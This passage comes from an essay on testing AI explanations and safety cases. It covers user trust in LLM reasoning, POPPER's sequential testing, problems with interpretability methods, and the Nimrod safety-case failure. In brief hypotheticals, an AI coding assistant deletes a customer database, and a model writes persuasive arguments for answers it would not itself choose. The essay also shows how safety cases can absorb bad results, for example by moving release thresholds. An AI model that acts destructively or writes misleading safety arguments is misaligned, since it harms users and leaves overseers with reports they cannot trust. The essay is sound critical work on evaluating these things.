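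A developer could also show users both cases from the start. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati tried this in a user study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (May 2026). They showed each participant, all high-school graduates, eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

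The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it. "False trust" is the share of the answers a group accepted that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy |
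|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, all four kinds of explanation reduced false trust, as they define it, compared with showing only the answer. They still conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments increased it. They concede the reduction in a footnote and attribute it to the participants' limited knowledge. They may be right, but that would mean explanations helped people who knew little, which is not the paper's main conclusion.

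The figures tentatively support a narrower point: one-sided arguments made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while two-sided explanations made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Each group made only about 200 judgements, so the difference between 53.8% and 60.4% could easily be chance.

Participants found the one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 57% for the reasoning. However, a different model had written the one-sided arguments after seeing the answer, so they could not have been an account of how DeepSeek-R1 reached it.

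### Generating the tests automatically

Working out what an explanation predicts takes effort, and someone who runs enough tests will eventually get a favourable result by luck. POPPER, a system described by Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, uses language models to design the tests and statistics to control the luck. A user gives it a hypothesis such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", an immune protein. It then repeats a cycle:

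1. One model proposes something that should be true if the gene has no such role, for example that its activity is unrelated to that of other genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. This model sees only the names and descriptions of the data, so it can't choose a test by peeking at the result.
2. A relevance checker, also a language model, discards the proposal if it doesn't follow from the gene having no role.
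3. Another model writes and runs the analysis and reports a p-value, the chance of a result at least this striking if the proposal is true.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds.

The conversion in the published example is

e = 0.5 / √p

If the gene has no role, each e-value averages at most 1, whatever the earlier results. The running product of the e-values then has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, so the system can stop as soon as it reaches 10, without the usual correction for repeated looks at the data. For ZAP70, the first test (p = 1.0) brought the product down to 0.5. The second (p = 0.0088) raised it to 2.67, the third produced no result, and the fourth (p = 0.00047) took it to 30.78, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

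To measure POPPER's errors, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their data to destroy any real relationship. POPPER wrongly accepted between 8% and 10% of hypotheses on the shuffled data, close to its 10% target, and accepted about 60% of true hypotheses. When they removed the relevance checker, the false acceptance rate rose to 34% on one set of hypotheses, because the system was refuting claims that had little to do with the question. Nine specialists did about as well as POPPER on one set of biological hypotheses but took nearly ten times as long.

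POPPER tests a user's hypothesis by trying to refute the opposite claim, that there is no relationship. If it fails, it reports only that the user's hypothesis is unvalidated. Karl Popper, by contrast, wanted the hypothesis itself to be exposed to refutation. The same calculations can do that if the user turns the hypothesis into a definite prediction, such as an effect of at least a certain size, and has the system try to refute that prediction.

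### Is there a detector for unfalsifiable text?

Nobody appears to have validated an automatic detector of unfalsifiable text. The closest is a classifier in *What Makes Medical Claims (Un)Verifiable?* (2024), trained to separate medical claims that experts could support or refute from those they couldn't. On a 0-to-1 scale that combines false alarms and misses, it scored 0.82 at recognising verifiable claims but only 0.27 at recognising unverifiable ones. Even a claim correctly labelled unverifiable may still be falsifiable, because the label only means that experts found no evidence at the time. *Searching for Structure in Unfalsifiable Claims* (Christensen, Warburg and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that groups online comments about hygiene in public toilets by theme. Many of the comments are unfalsifiable, but the system doesn't identify which ones.

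A detector might learn to flag wording such as "safe when used properly", but it could not predict from a single text how the author will respond to the next bad result, and the fault is often in that response. Current language models can probably suggest good questions to ask about a claim, but nobody seems to have measured how often they are right when they call a claim unfalsifiable.

### One loan refusal, tested each way

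Li (2026) notes in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* that lenders in the United States must give a specific reason when they refuse credit. Only specific reasons are worth testing. In a sample dialogue from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), a system tells a refused applicant that a higher income "could improve your overall evaluation". That statement would still be true if the applicant doubled their income and the system refused them again.

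Suppose instead that a bank's model recommends rejecting an applicant and gives this explanation: "The applicant has had four jobs in three years and owes $10,000." This implies that the model would be more likely to approve the same applicant if they had held one job in that time, or if they owed less. The bank writes down both predictions before testing them. The results below are invented.

To test simulatability, the bank finds 200 past applications that differ from this one in one or two details. Observers correctly predict the model's advice for 140 of them without the explanation and 152 with it, a normalized gain of 20%. The overall gain hides a drop from 42 to 33 correct predictions on the 60 applications with a different job history. On the other 140, correct predictions rise from 98 to 119.

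**Stated and measured reasons.** The bank now runs the original application 50 times and gets 45 refusals, or 90%. It then changes one detail at a time and runs each changed version 50 times.

| Change | Refusals | Measured effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four jobs become one | 88% | 0.002 | 96% |
| $10,000 debt becomes $2,000 | 36% | 0.86 | 90% |
| Postcode moves to a richer district | 52% | 0.47 | 0% |

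The debt affected the decision, as the explanation said, but the job changes did not, and the explanation omitted the postcode, which did. The correlation between the last two columns is about −0.1. An applicant who believed the explanation might stay in a bad job for years to improve their chances, and the bank might not notice that its model penalises poor districts.

The bank could also compare the explanation with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does this and treats a model's own reasons as unverified claims. The bank should calculate the values on the model that made the decision, because SHAP can rank the factors differently for different models. Li found that this sometimes happened even among accurate models trained on the same simulated credit scores.

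When the bank asks for the smallest change that would have led to approval, the model's answer is two jobs instead of four. In fresh conversations, the model still rejects the application with that change 45 times out of 50, so the answer is invalid. When the bank doesn't ask for a small change, the answer is one job, no debt and an income of $150,000. The model approves that application every time, but the applicant learns almost nothing from the answer.

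The bank asks the model for an equally good argument for approval. The model writes that four employers in three years, each paying more than the last, suggest the applicant is in demand. Loan officers who don't know the model's advice find this as convincing as the case for refusal. The job history therefore gives them no reason to prefer either verdict until they find out whether the applicant's pay really rose. They are more likely to ask about pay if the bank routinely shows them both arguments.

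**Tests in the style of POPPER.** The bank starts from the assumption that job changes make no difference and tries to refute it. Two batches of applications give p-values of 0.64 and 0.25, which become e-values of 0.625 and 1. Their product, 0.625, is far below the threshold of 10, so the stated reason is unvalidated, though a defender could still say that the tests were too small. The bank then tests the explanation's prediction that refusals should fall by at least 20 percentage points with one job instead of four, a figure it fixed in advance. Two new batches give p-values of 0.01 and 0.04 against that prediction, which become e-values of 5 and 2.5. Their product, 12.5, exceeds the threshold, so the bank should stop giving job changes as a reason for the refusal.

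## Explanations of a model's internal workings

The bank could only change an application and see what the model advised. With access to a model's weights, interpretability researchers can also study its computation. They typically claim that a named part of the network, or an algorithm it runs, produces some behaviour. For example, a language model given "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben handed the keys to" should continue with "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, to a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections.

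Other claims concern single neurons or features (patterns of activation across many neurons). There are far too many for people to label, so researchers have another model read passages that activate a feature and write a description, such as "words about the sea". To score the description, researchers show it to a language model along with passages in which some words are marked, and ask whether the marked words activated the feature. The description is falsifiable because it can fail this test. But it only covers when the feature is active, and a feature could be active around sea words without affecting what the model being explained writes.

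### The demand for falsifiable claims

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too much on appealing pictures. Their main example was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the networks' weights with random numbers, and many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network. People found the maps convincing because they highlighted edges, which people also notice.

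Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a claim in stages, using neurons that respond selectively to one feature:

- Very weak: these neurons are the foundation of how networks work. Nobody could say what would refute this.
- Weak: if such neurons matter, researchers should find some. This is falsifiable, but the neurons could exist and do nothing.
- Average: if networks need them for accuracy, switching them off should reduce it.
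- Strong: switching off neurons that respond to curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and by more for the more selective neurons. If the network relies on patterns across neurons instead, removing the curve pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

Claims of the "average" kind have failed when tested. One team found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When other researchers switched it off, the network still judged sentiment almost as well as before.

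*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes falsifiability in its definition of mechanistic interpretability. Under this definition, a valid explanation must also concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that really exist inside the network, and trace an unbroken chain of causes. The paper also distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps match the network's.

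Their companion paper shows why falsifiability isn't enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two published explanations of how the same model performs the same task. Both looked valid, but they contradict each other. The paper therefore adds further standards, including that an explanation be hard to vary. It scores an explanation E as

log P(data | E) − complexity of E

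and calls E hard to vary if no small edit would raise the score. This penalises patches added to absorb awkward results, though two very different explanations could both meet the standard.

### Every explanation of a very small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how many explanations can pass the usual tests, using networks small enough that they could search all or nearly all the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Researchers would like to know which one the network uses, and where.

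They tried both of the field's main strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, they ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, 45,543 in all.

In the algorithm-first strategy, researchers start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that could hold its intermediate values. To test a match, they run the network on one input, replace the activations that supposedly hold a value with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of swaps that produce the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network. Both achieved 100%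 accuracy, and together they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the disagreement, because they count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations. But two different algorithms passed every swap, so that evidence doesn't justify the claim that "the network uses this algorithm". Statisticians would call the explanation not identifiable, meaning that the evidence isn't enough to distinguish it from the alternatives.

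As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-first explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

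All of these explanations are falsifiable, since any of them could have failed. The difficulty is that the tests don't separate them. If two circuits both predict every output correctly, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and more outputs of the same kind will never change it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) puts this generally. Let o be everything that observers record and z the hidden mechanism. Any rule q(z | o) for assigning mechanisms to records gives a complete account

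p(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o)

and adding this up over every possible z always returns p(o). Observers who knew p(o) exactly would still be unable to choose between the rules without some further assumption or a new kind of evidence.

### The same problem in a language model

Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but they think anyone who expects this should show why. The best evidence so far comes from GPT-2 small, which is larger than their networks but still tiny by current standards. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) imagines two competent analysts who document the same system for European regulators, using the same software but different settings, all taken from published work. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings on the task of choosing between two names, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement for the regulator.

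Only 7,561 combinations produced a statement. Two statements picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers, and the next most common, at 28%, to late layers.

Part of the disagreement was about how many components were involved. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by the layers they pointed to, disagreement fell to 27%. Random circuits of matching size disagreed 38% of the time, so the real ones carried some information. The study gives every published setting equal weight, although some are probably worse than others. But standardizing the most influential choice, the measure of a circuit's quality, still left 59% disagreement on the full statements.

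### When any algorithm fits any network

Swap tests come from a theory called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a foundation for interpretability and warns against "just-so" stories with no connection to what happens inside a model. Applying the theory requires an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Most researchers use linear maps, though the theory doesn't require them. Linear maps can rotate the activations but can't transform them nonlinearly.

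Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the swap test is empty. Any algorithm for a task fits any network, provided that:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
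4. The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers swaps in which the inserted values come from running real inputs, which is what researchers use in practice. Roughly, it holds because an unrestricted map can recover the input from the activations, itself run the algorithm that the researcher attributes to the network, and then output activations that give the required answer.

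The fifth condition turned out to be unnecessary in experiments. Sutter and colleagues tested untrained language models, which couldn't do the names task at all. With a complicated enough map, an algorithm for the task still passed 100% of the swaps. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on a fully trained model.

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that researchers can learn one that works on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training examples, it did badly. Testing a map on new cases is therefore useful, because a map that has only memorised its training examples should fail.

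### Random networks as a control

In 2009 researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" brain regions, because they had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a similar check for AI. Researchers would apply their method to a copy of the network with random weights, which can't have learned anything, and see whether the method still returns an explanation. The check can take little compute, because 20 random copies can be enough. If the real network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

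In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared model-written descriptions of features in trained transformers with descriptions of features in transformers with random weights. They found the features with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a small number of patterns from a large learned dictionary. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, descriptions scored about as well for random weights as for trained ones, though the gap was wider in small models.

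The descriptions of the random networks' features could still be accurate, since most of those features responded to one or a few particular words. Heap and colleagues suggest that even a random network preserves some of the structure of the text it processes. A high score therefore can't support the further claim that the model learned the feature.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at, or held close to, random values. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour with their features. The researchers also built artificial data with known features. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features,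 although they reproduced the data well enough to look successful.

A random control can show that a score is uninformative, but it can't choose between two explanations that both beat it.

### Predicted interventions

To choose between rival explanations, researchers need an experiment for which the explanations predict different results. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words could be detecting doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. A sentence about a male nurse could distinguish the two explanations because it mentions a man who is not a doctor, which the training texts never do. Lee and colleagues ask that a falsifiable claim about a model's internals identify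 a component that behaves consistently, predict the effect of changing it, and set a clear standard for success.

Researchers sometimes switch off a component and see no change in the model's behaviour because another part of the network has compensated. They can make that explanation testable by naming the backup part and predicting that switching off both parts will stop the behaviour.

Restricting the alignment map also rules out rival explanations, but a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss any information the network stores in a non-linear form. One who allows more complicated maps may fit an algorithm the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set the limit. It is probably best to choose the kind of map before seeing the results and to report how well it does on a random network.

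### Pass marks fixed beforehand

Mahale set pass marks before the main analysis and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, so that neither could be presented as a surprise. Even on the loosest standard, evidence would be fit to file only if the most common statement covered at least 80% of the settings, but it covered 41%.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four marks for a complete explanation of a small network that checks whether brackets match:

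| What McCann compared | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network's outputs and the correct algorithm's | Average divergence below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the limit |
| The network's weights and the explanation's | Largest average squared error below 0.001 | Passed automatically |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing a component's activity | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |
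| Predicted and measured harm from removing a component | Correlation above 0.99 | Passed automatically |

McCann acknowledges that these passes were automatic. The explanation was a tidied copy of the network's own weights, so its weights had to match the network's, and the prediction method was mathematically bound to agree with the measurements. Setting a pass mark in advance doesn't help if the test can't be failed. When McCann applied the explanation to copies of the network trained from different random starts, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. This failure led to the paper's main finding, that separately trained networks can store the same information in rotated forms.

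### Can several explanations be acceptable?

Many philosophers of science would not be troubled by the 85 circuits. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) objects to the assumption that a network has one true breakdown into parts, since biologists routinely use different accounts of the same organism for different purposes. Méloux and colleagues mention a similar case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. On this view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does.

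Ayonrinde and Jaburi disagree, because they think a network contains a single explanation for researchers to uncover. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that anyone who believes this has even more reason to want evidence that distinguishes that explanation from others.

The pluralist reply seems right when the rival explanations predict the same result for every possible intervention. The two versions of mechanics do, but most explanations of networks have passed only a narrow set of tests. An engineer who believed that a behaviour came from early layers would edit different weights from one who believed that it came from late layers, and at least one of these edits might not work as expected.

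The difference matters most when a developer wants to remove a dangerous ability. Each of the 85 circuits could compute XOR alone, so finding one doesn't show that the network depends on it. Before disabling a circuit, a developer should predict that the ability will disappear, and afterward have testers try hard to bring it out in other ways.

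## How a safety case can absorb bad news

The people who write a safety case usually also decide what each new finding means for it, so they can often keep its conclusion whatever the findings are. Britain's Ministry of Defence had a safety case like this for the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan when fuel reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died.

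### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a ministry team drew up the safety case between 2001 and 2005. After the accident, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an official review, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. Instead, many of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

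Those 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most probably overflowed during mid-air refuelling, and British Aerospace had fitted the permanent equipment for such refuelling only in about 1989, so roughly half of the record came from before that change. The aircraft also had a history of fuel leaks. In a later lecture, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave describes the leaks as a case of "the normalization of deviance", in which people get used to a fault because it hasn't yet led to a disaster.

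BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards in the safety case "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The hazard that proved fatal, a fire around the hot pipe, had both labels. At the handover, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work. The ministry's team later rated the fire risk "Tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave came to see many military safety cases as self-fulfilling prophecies, because their authors argued that the equipment was safe and didn't examine what might make it unsafe. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered the idea and rejected it. He still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly.

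### How much confirmation bias explains

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson raised a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what you already believe and ignore the rest. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a discussion on the System Safety Mailing List, the computer scientist Peter Ladkin described the process in steps: you believe something, act as if it were true, experience the world as if it were true, and end up believing it more. The Nimrod fits this pattern well. People who thought the aircraft was safe treated the analysis as paperwork, so it gave them little reason to worry.

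In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's safety case rules for offshore oil, accepted Leveson's point about bias and said it is why regulators in Britain and Australia put so much effort into challenging the cases they receive. He also disputed Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, because he could find no source for it.

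In the System Safety Mailing List's *NYTimes* thread (2014), the safety researcher Andrew Rae reported Leveson's view that regulators slip into the same way of thinking as the people presenting the evidence. Ladkin asked why, in that case, the engineers who approve designs in civil aviation don't suffer badly from the same bias. The Nimrod case doesn't settle this, because the independent adviser who failed to catch the problem hadn't read the reports, and that failure is weak evidence of how well a diligent adviser would do.

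### Fallacies in three real safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked at how often faulty reasoning turns up in published safety cases. Two reviewers read three cases separately, marked the passages they thought were faulty, and then agreed on a final list:

- 29 fallacies in a case for letting aircraft fly closer together vertically over Europe
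- 14 in a preliminary case for managing European airspace as a single system
- 2 in a case for burying radioactive waste in Swiss clay

These counts are rough. About half of the 29 are instances of one poor inference. In one passage, the claim that the design of the flight crews' training is valid has four supporting statements, but three of them state only that somebody had specified parts of the training. The reviewers also had only four of the 29 in common, partly because one of them stopped marking the repeated inference after the first few times.

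Greenwell and colleagues compiled a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check for, drawing on this survey and on textbooks. They left out some that occur when people answer objections, because safety cases seldom contain refutations. This is worrying because the finished document may not show what its authors did when a result went against them, whereas a reviewer can find a gap between a claim and its evidence by reading it.

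### Six ways to keep the conclusion

The table lists six ways a safety argument can survive a bad result, with the logical form of each and a question to expose it.

| Pattern | How the argument runs | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined term | The system is safe. It causes a harm. "Safe" never meant that this harm would not happen. | Which harm would count as unsafe, and where did you write that down? |
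| Narrowed boundary | The system is safe. One part of it fails. That part was never in the system. | Will people go on using the part you have left out? |
| Moved threshold | Risk below a limit is acceptable. The result is above it. The limit should have been higher. | Apart from this result, what shows that the old limit was wrong? |
| Empty search | We looked for danger and found none, so there is none. | How many known faults has the same search found? |
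| Contained doubt | Here are some doubts. Each is minor. The conclusion stands unchanged. | What would the conclusion have been without these doubts? |
| Credit both ways | If the test goes well, the system is safe. If it goes badly, the system is also safe. | Which result would you have reported as bad news? |

A safety case can absorb bad news if its terms are undefined. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works through a case for an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". If nobody defined "routine", the maker could blame any overdose on unusual use. Hawkins therefore ties "routine use" to the user's guide, and defines "adequately safe" to mean that the maker has reduced every hazard as low as reasonably practicable.

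Wilkinson points out that British courts had been interpreting "reasonably practicable" in compensation cases for many years before the phrase went into the country's main workplace safety law in the 1970s. The phrase is therefore less elastic than it may look. A developer that calls its model "aligned" has no such history to rely on, so it has to define the term itself.

**Narrowed boundaries.** Suppose a developer claims that its coding assistant doesn't damage customers' data. The assistant then deletes a database through another company's plug-in, and the developer replies that its safety case covers only the assistant. Customers still use the two together, so the risk to them hasn't changed. A boundary can also be too narrow from the start. The safety case for managing Europe's airspace as a whole argued that each region was safe, but it didn't consider how controllers hand aircraft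 over from one region to the next.

**Moved thresholds.** Suppose a developer promises not to release a model if it raises beginners' success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 20 percentage points. The increase is 26 points, and the developer announces that 30 is a more sensible limit. It may be, but the developer chose it knowing the model would pass. The developer could instead record that the model failed under the old limit and apply the new one only to later models. If it can't wait for a later model, it could ask experts who haven't seen the result to set the limit.

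A thorough search that finds nothing is good evidence that there is nothing to find. Greenwell and colleagues include this exception in their definition of "arguing from ignorance". It was needed in the radioactive waste case, where one reviewer marked a passage as this fallacy but both reviewers later agreed that the reasoning was sound.

Rae and another safety researcher, Rob Alexander, use the term "probative blindness" for safety work that raises people's confidence without being able to reveal danger. If a test has only a 5% chance of finding a fault and never raises a false alarm, a clean result should raise someone's confidence that there is no fault from 50% to about 51%. A report of several hundred pages may make them feel far more confident. When QinetiQ approved reports it hadn't read, its approval was no evidence, because it would have approved them whatever was in them.

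**Contained doubts.** A safety case might state on one page that testers had only two weeks, and on another that some tests used an earlier version of the model. If the conclusion is worded exactly as it would have been without these admissions, they have had no effect. Small doubts also add up. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) draws on a similar warning from the philosopher Catherine Elgin that simply adding claims weakens confidence in the overall judgement.

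**A developer can take credit for either of two opposite results.** The developer in the opening example did this with refusals and blocked replies, and a company can do it with user complaints. If it receives few complaints, it can say its product has few problems, and if it receives many, it can say its new complaints button is working. The second explanation may well be true. The company could check it by looking for problems in a random sample of conversations each month, because the button doesn't affect how many problems occur.

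Tim Kelly, a safety engineer whose list of common traps Haddon-Cave recommends, calls a document full of such replies an "apologetic safety case", in which something doesn't quite work as intended "but it's OK because...". The writers are often trying to avoid an expensive redesign.

### Pathological coherence

Each of these replies can look reasonable on its own, and together they can make a document in which everything fits. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, call this "pathological coherence". A safety case has it when its parts agree with one another only because its authors ignored or suppressed something that they should have considered. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers look for it by asking, in slightly different words:

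- Have the authors left out awkward facts?
- Do they admit doubts in one place and cancel them in the overall conclusion?
- Have they taken other explanations seriously?
- Does the case hang together only because they narrowed the system's boundary?
- Do they report experts who disagree, or smooth the disagreement away?
- Does the case resist or absorb anomalies too easily?

Anomalies are findings that the authors didn't expect. The last question is the hardest to answer because Barrett and colleagues don't say how easy is too easy. A reviewer could make the question more definite by listing every surprising result from the past year, good and bad, and noting whether each one changed the conclusion, the stated confidence or the conditions of use. If good surprises raised the developer's confidence and bad ones never lowered it, the case is probably absorbing the bad ones. If neither kind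 changed anything, the surprises may have been trivial, so the reviewer would have to look at them one by one.

Barrett and colleagues also say that a decision-maker who feels that something is wrong with a case, but can't say what, should search for a fact that somebody has glossed over. They record it if the search removes the unease, and otherwise the unease becomes a defeater that has to be answered in the case. This seems sensible, although a person who already assumes that the system is safe may never feel uneasy.

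They tried their method on a fictional robotics company deciding whether to use an AI coding agent, and found that it led to changes in the system and the decision as well as in the argument. They also devised tests of whether the decision-maker understands the case, but have not yet tried them on anyone. The questions above are good ones for a reviewer to ask, but there is little evidence so far about how many bad cases a reviewer would catch by asking them.

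### Safety cases that AI writes

Barrett and colleagues note that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system. We can no longer assume this, because a language model can write a safety case in minutes. The experiments on models' explanations in earlier sections make this more worrying, since they show that models can write persuasive arguments for answers they wouldn't choose themselves.

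The Nimrod reports at least had visible gaps. BAE Systems had marked hazards as open and written vague recommendations for further work, which an attentive reader could have questioned. A language model writing about the same hazards could fill those gaps with confident prose. Bloomfield expects such errors to be hard for reviewers to detect. Reviewers may also discuss a case less when it reaches them complete, and the text may stop matching how people operate the system.

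Readers also easily overestimate how well they understand a safety case. Bloomfield cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand how something works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A fluent safety case could give both its nominal author and its reviewer this illusion.

Bloomfield doesn't oppose automation. The paper describes a tool, built for a US defence research project, that assembles safety cases from theories people have checked beforehand. Such tools could find evidence that the argument never uses and make cases easier to review by removing pointless differences between them. Bloomfield offers arguments for both the benefits and the dangers but no measurements of either.

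The proposed remedies mostly test people. Bloomfield suggests giving reviewers a plausible but flawed AI-written argument to see whether they notice the flaw, or asking them to defend a case without the tool that helped produce it. Barrett and colleagues would also have the decision-maker predict how the case would change if a piece of evidence proved weaker than it looked. A decision-maker who can't predict this doesn't know what the conclusion depends on.

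A developer could also easily test the model by giving it the real test results and a copy with several important passes changed to failures, and asking for a safety case from each. If the model concludes that the system is safe both times, its safety case is not evidence that the system is safe.

### When narrowing a claim is honest

Developers can reasonably reply to much of this that reviewers are supposed to find problems, and that the right response to a problem is often to claim less. Haddon-Cave endorses the view that no system is absolutely safe and that organisations normally release systems with limitations. Barrett and colleagues treat it as normal for a team to find a possible flaw in its argument and then permit the system only for less critical work than planned.

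What happens outside the document can show whether a revised claim is a correction or an evasion. Suppose the maker of Hawkins's pump learns that children have been pressing the buttons at home and giving their parents too much insulin, and narrows its claim from "adequately safe for routine use" to "adequately safe for use in hospitals". If it also stops selling the pump for home use, recalls the pumps already in homes, and predicts that no such overdoses will happen on hospital wards, it has corrected a mistake at some cost to itself. If it prints "hospital use only" on the box but keeps supplying pharmacies, it has evaded the problem, because patients face the same risk as before.

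In the honest version, the maker narrowed the permitted uses of the pump, while in the evasive version it narrowed only what its safety case has to examine. Barrett and colleagues give a supporting example, in which a team that finds a flaw may have to widen its description of the system because it has discovered that safety depends on something it left out.

Other signs help when the change in use is hard to see. An honest correction usually keeps the old claim on record alongside the finding that refuted it, and gives a reason that would have applied even if the result had been welcome. Unlike an ad hoc rescue, it also makes a prediction that could fail. Leaving something out of a safety case can be fine if another case covers it. For example, the developer of the coding assistant could reasonably exclude the plug-in if somebody had written a safety case for the assistant and plug-in together.

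Critics, like developers, can make unfalsifiable claims. If a critic calls a developer stubborn for keeping a claim and evasive for changing it, the accusation fits every response and gives the developer no reason to admit an error. A fair critic should be able to say in advance what correction they would accept.

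## Methods for challenging a safety case

Safety engineers ask critics of a safety case for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a specific part of the case. A defeater gives the developer something definite to answer, unlike a general objection that the case is unconvincing. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of defeater, aimed at a claim, at its evidence, or at the inference from the evidence to the claim.

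Suppose a developer claims that it would take its model offline within a day of learning that the model was no longer safe. Its evidence is a drill in which staff shut the model down in six hours. A critic could raise any of these:

- A rebutting defeater, against the claim: last spring the developer learned of a serious fault and left the model running for four days.
- An undermining defeater, against the evidence: the person timing the drill started the clock only once everyone had reached the office.
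- An undercutting defeater, against the inference: the drill used a test system that earned no money, and in a real emergency executives would be under pressure to keep the model running.

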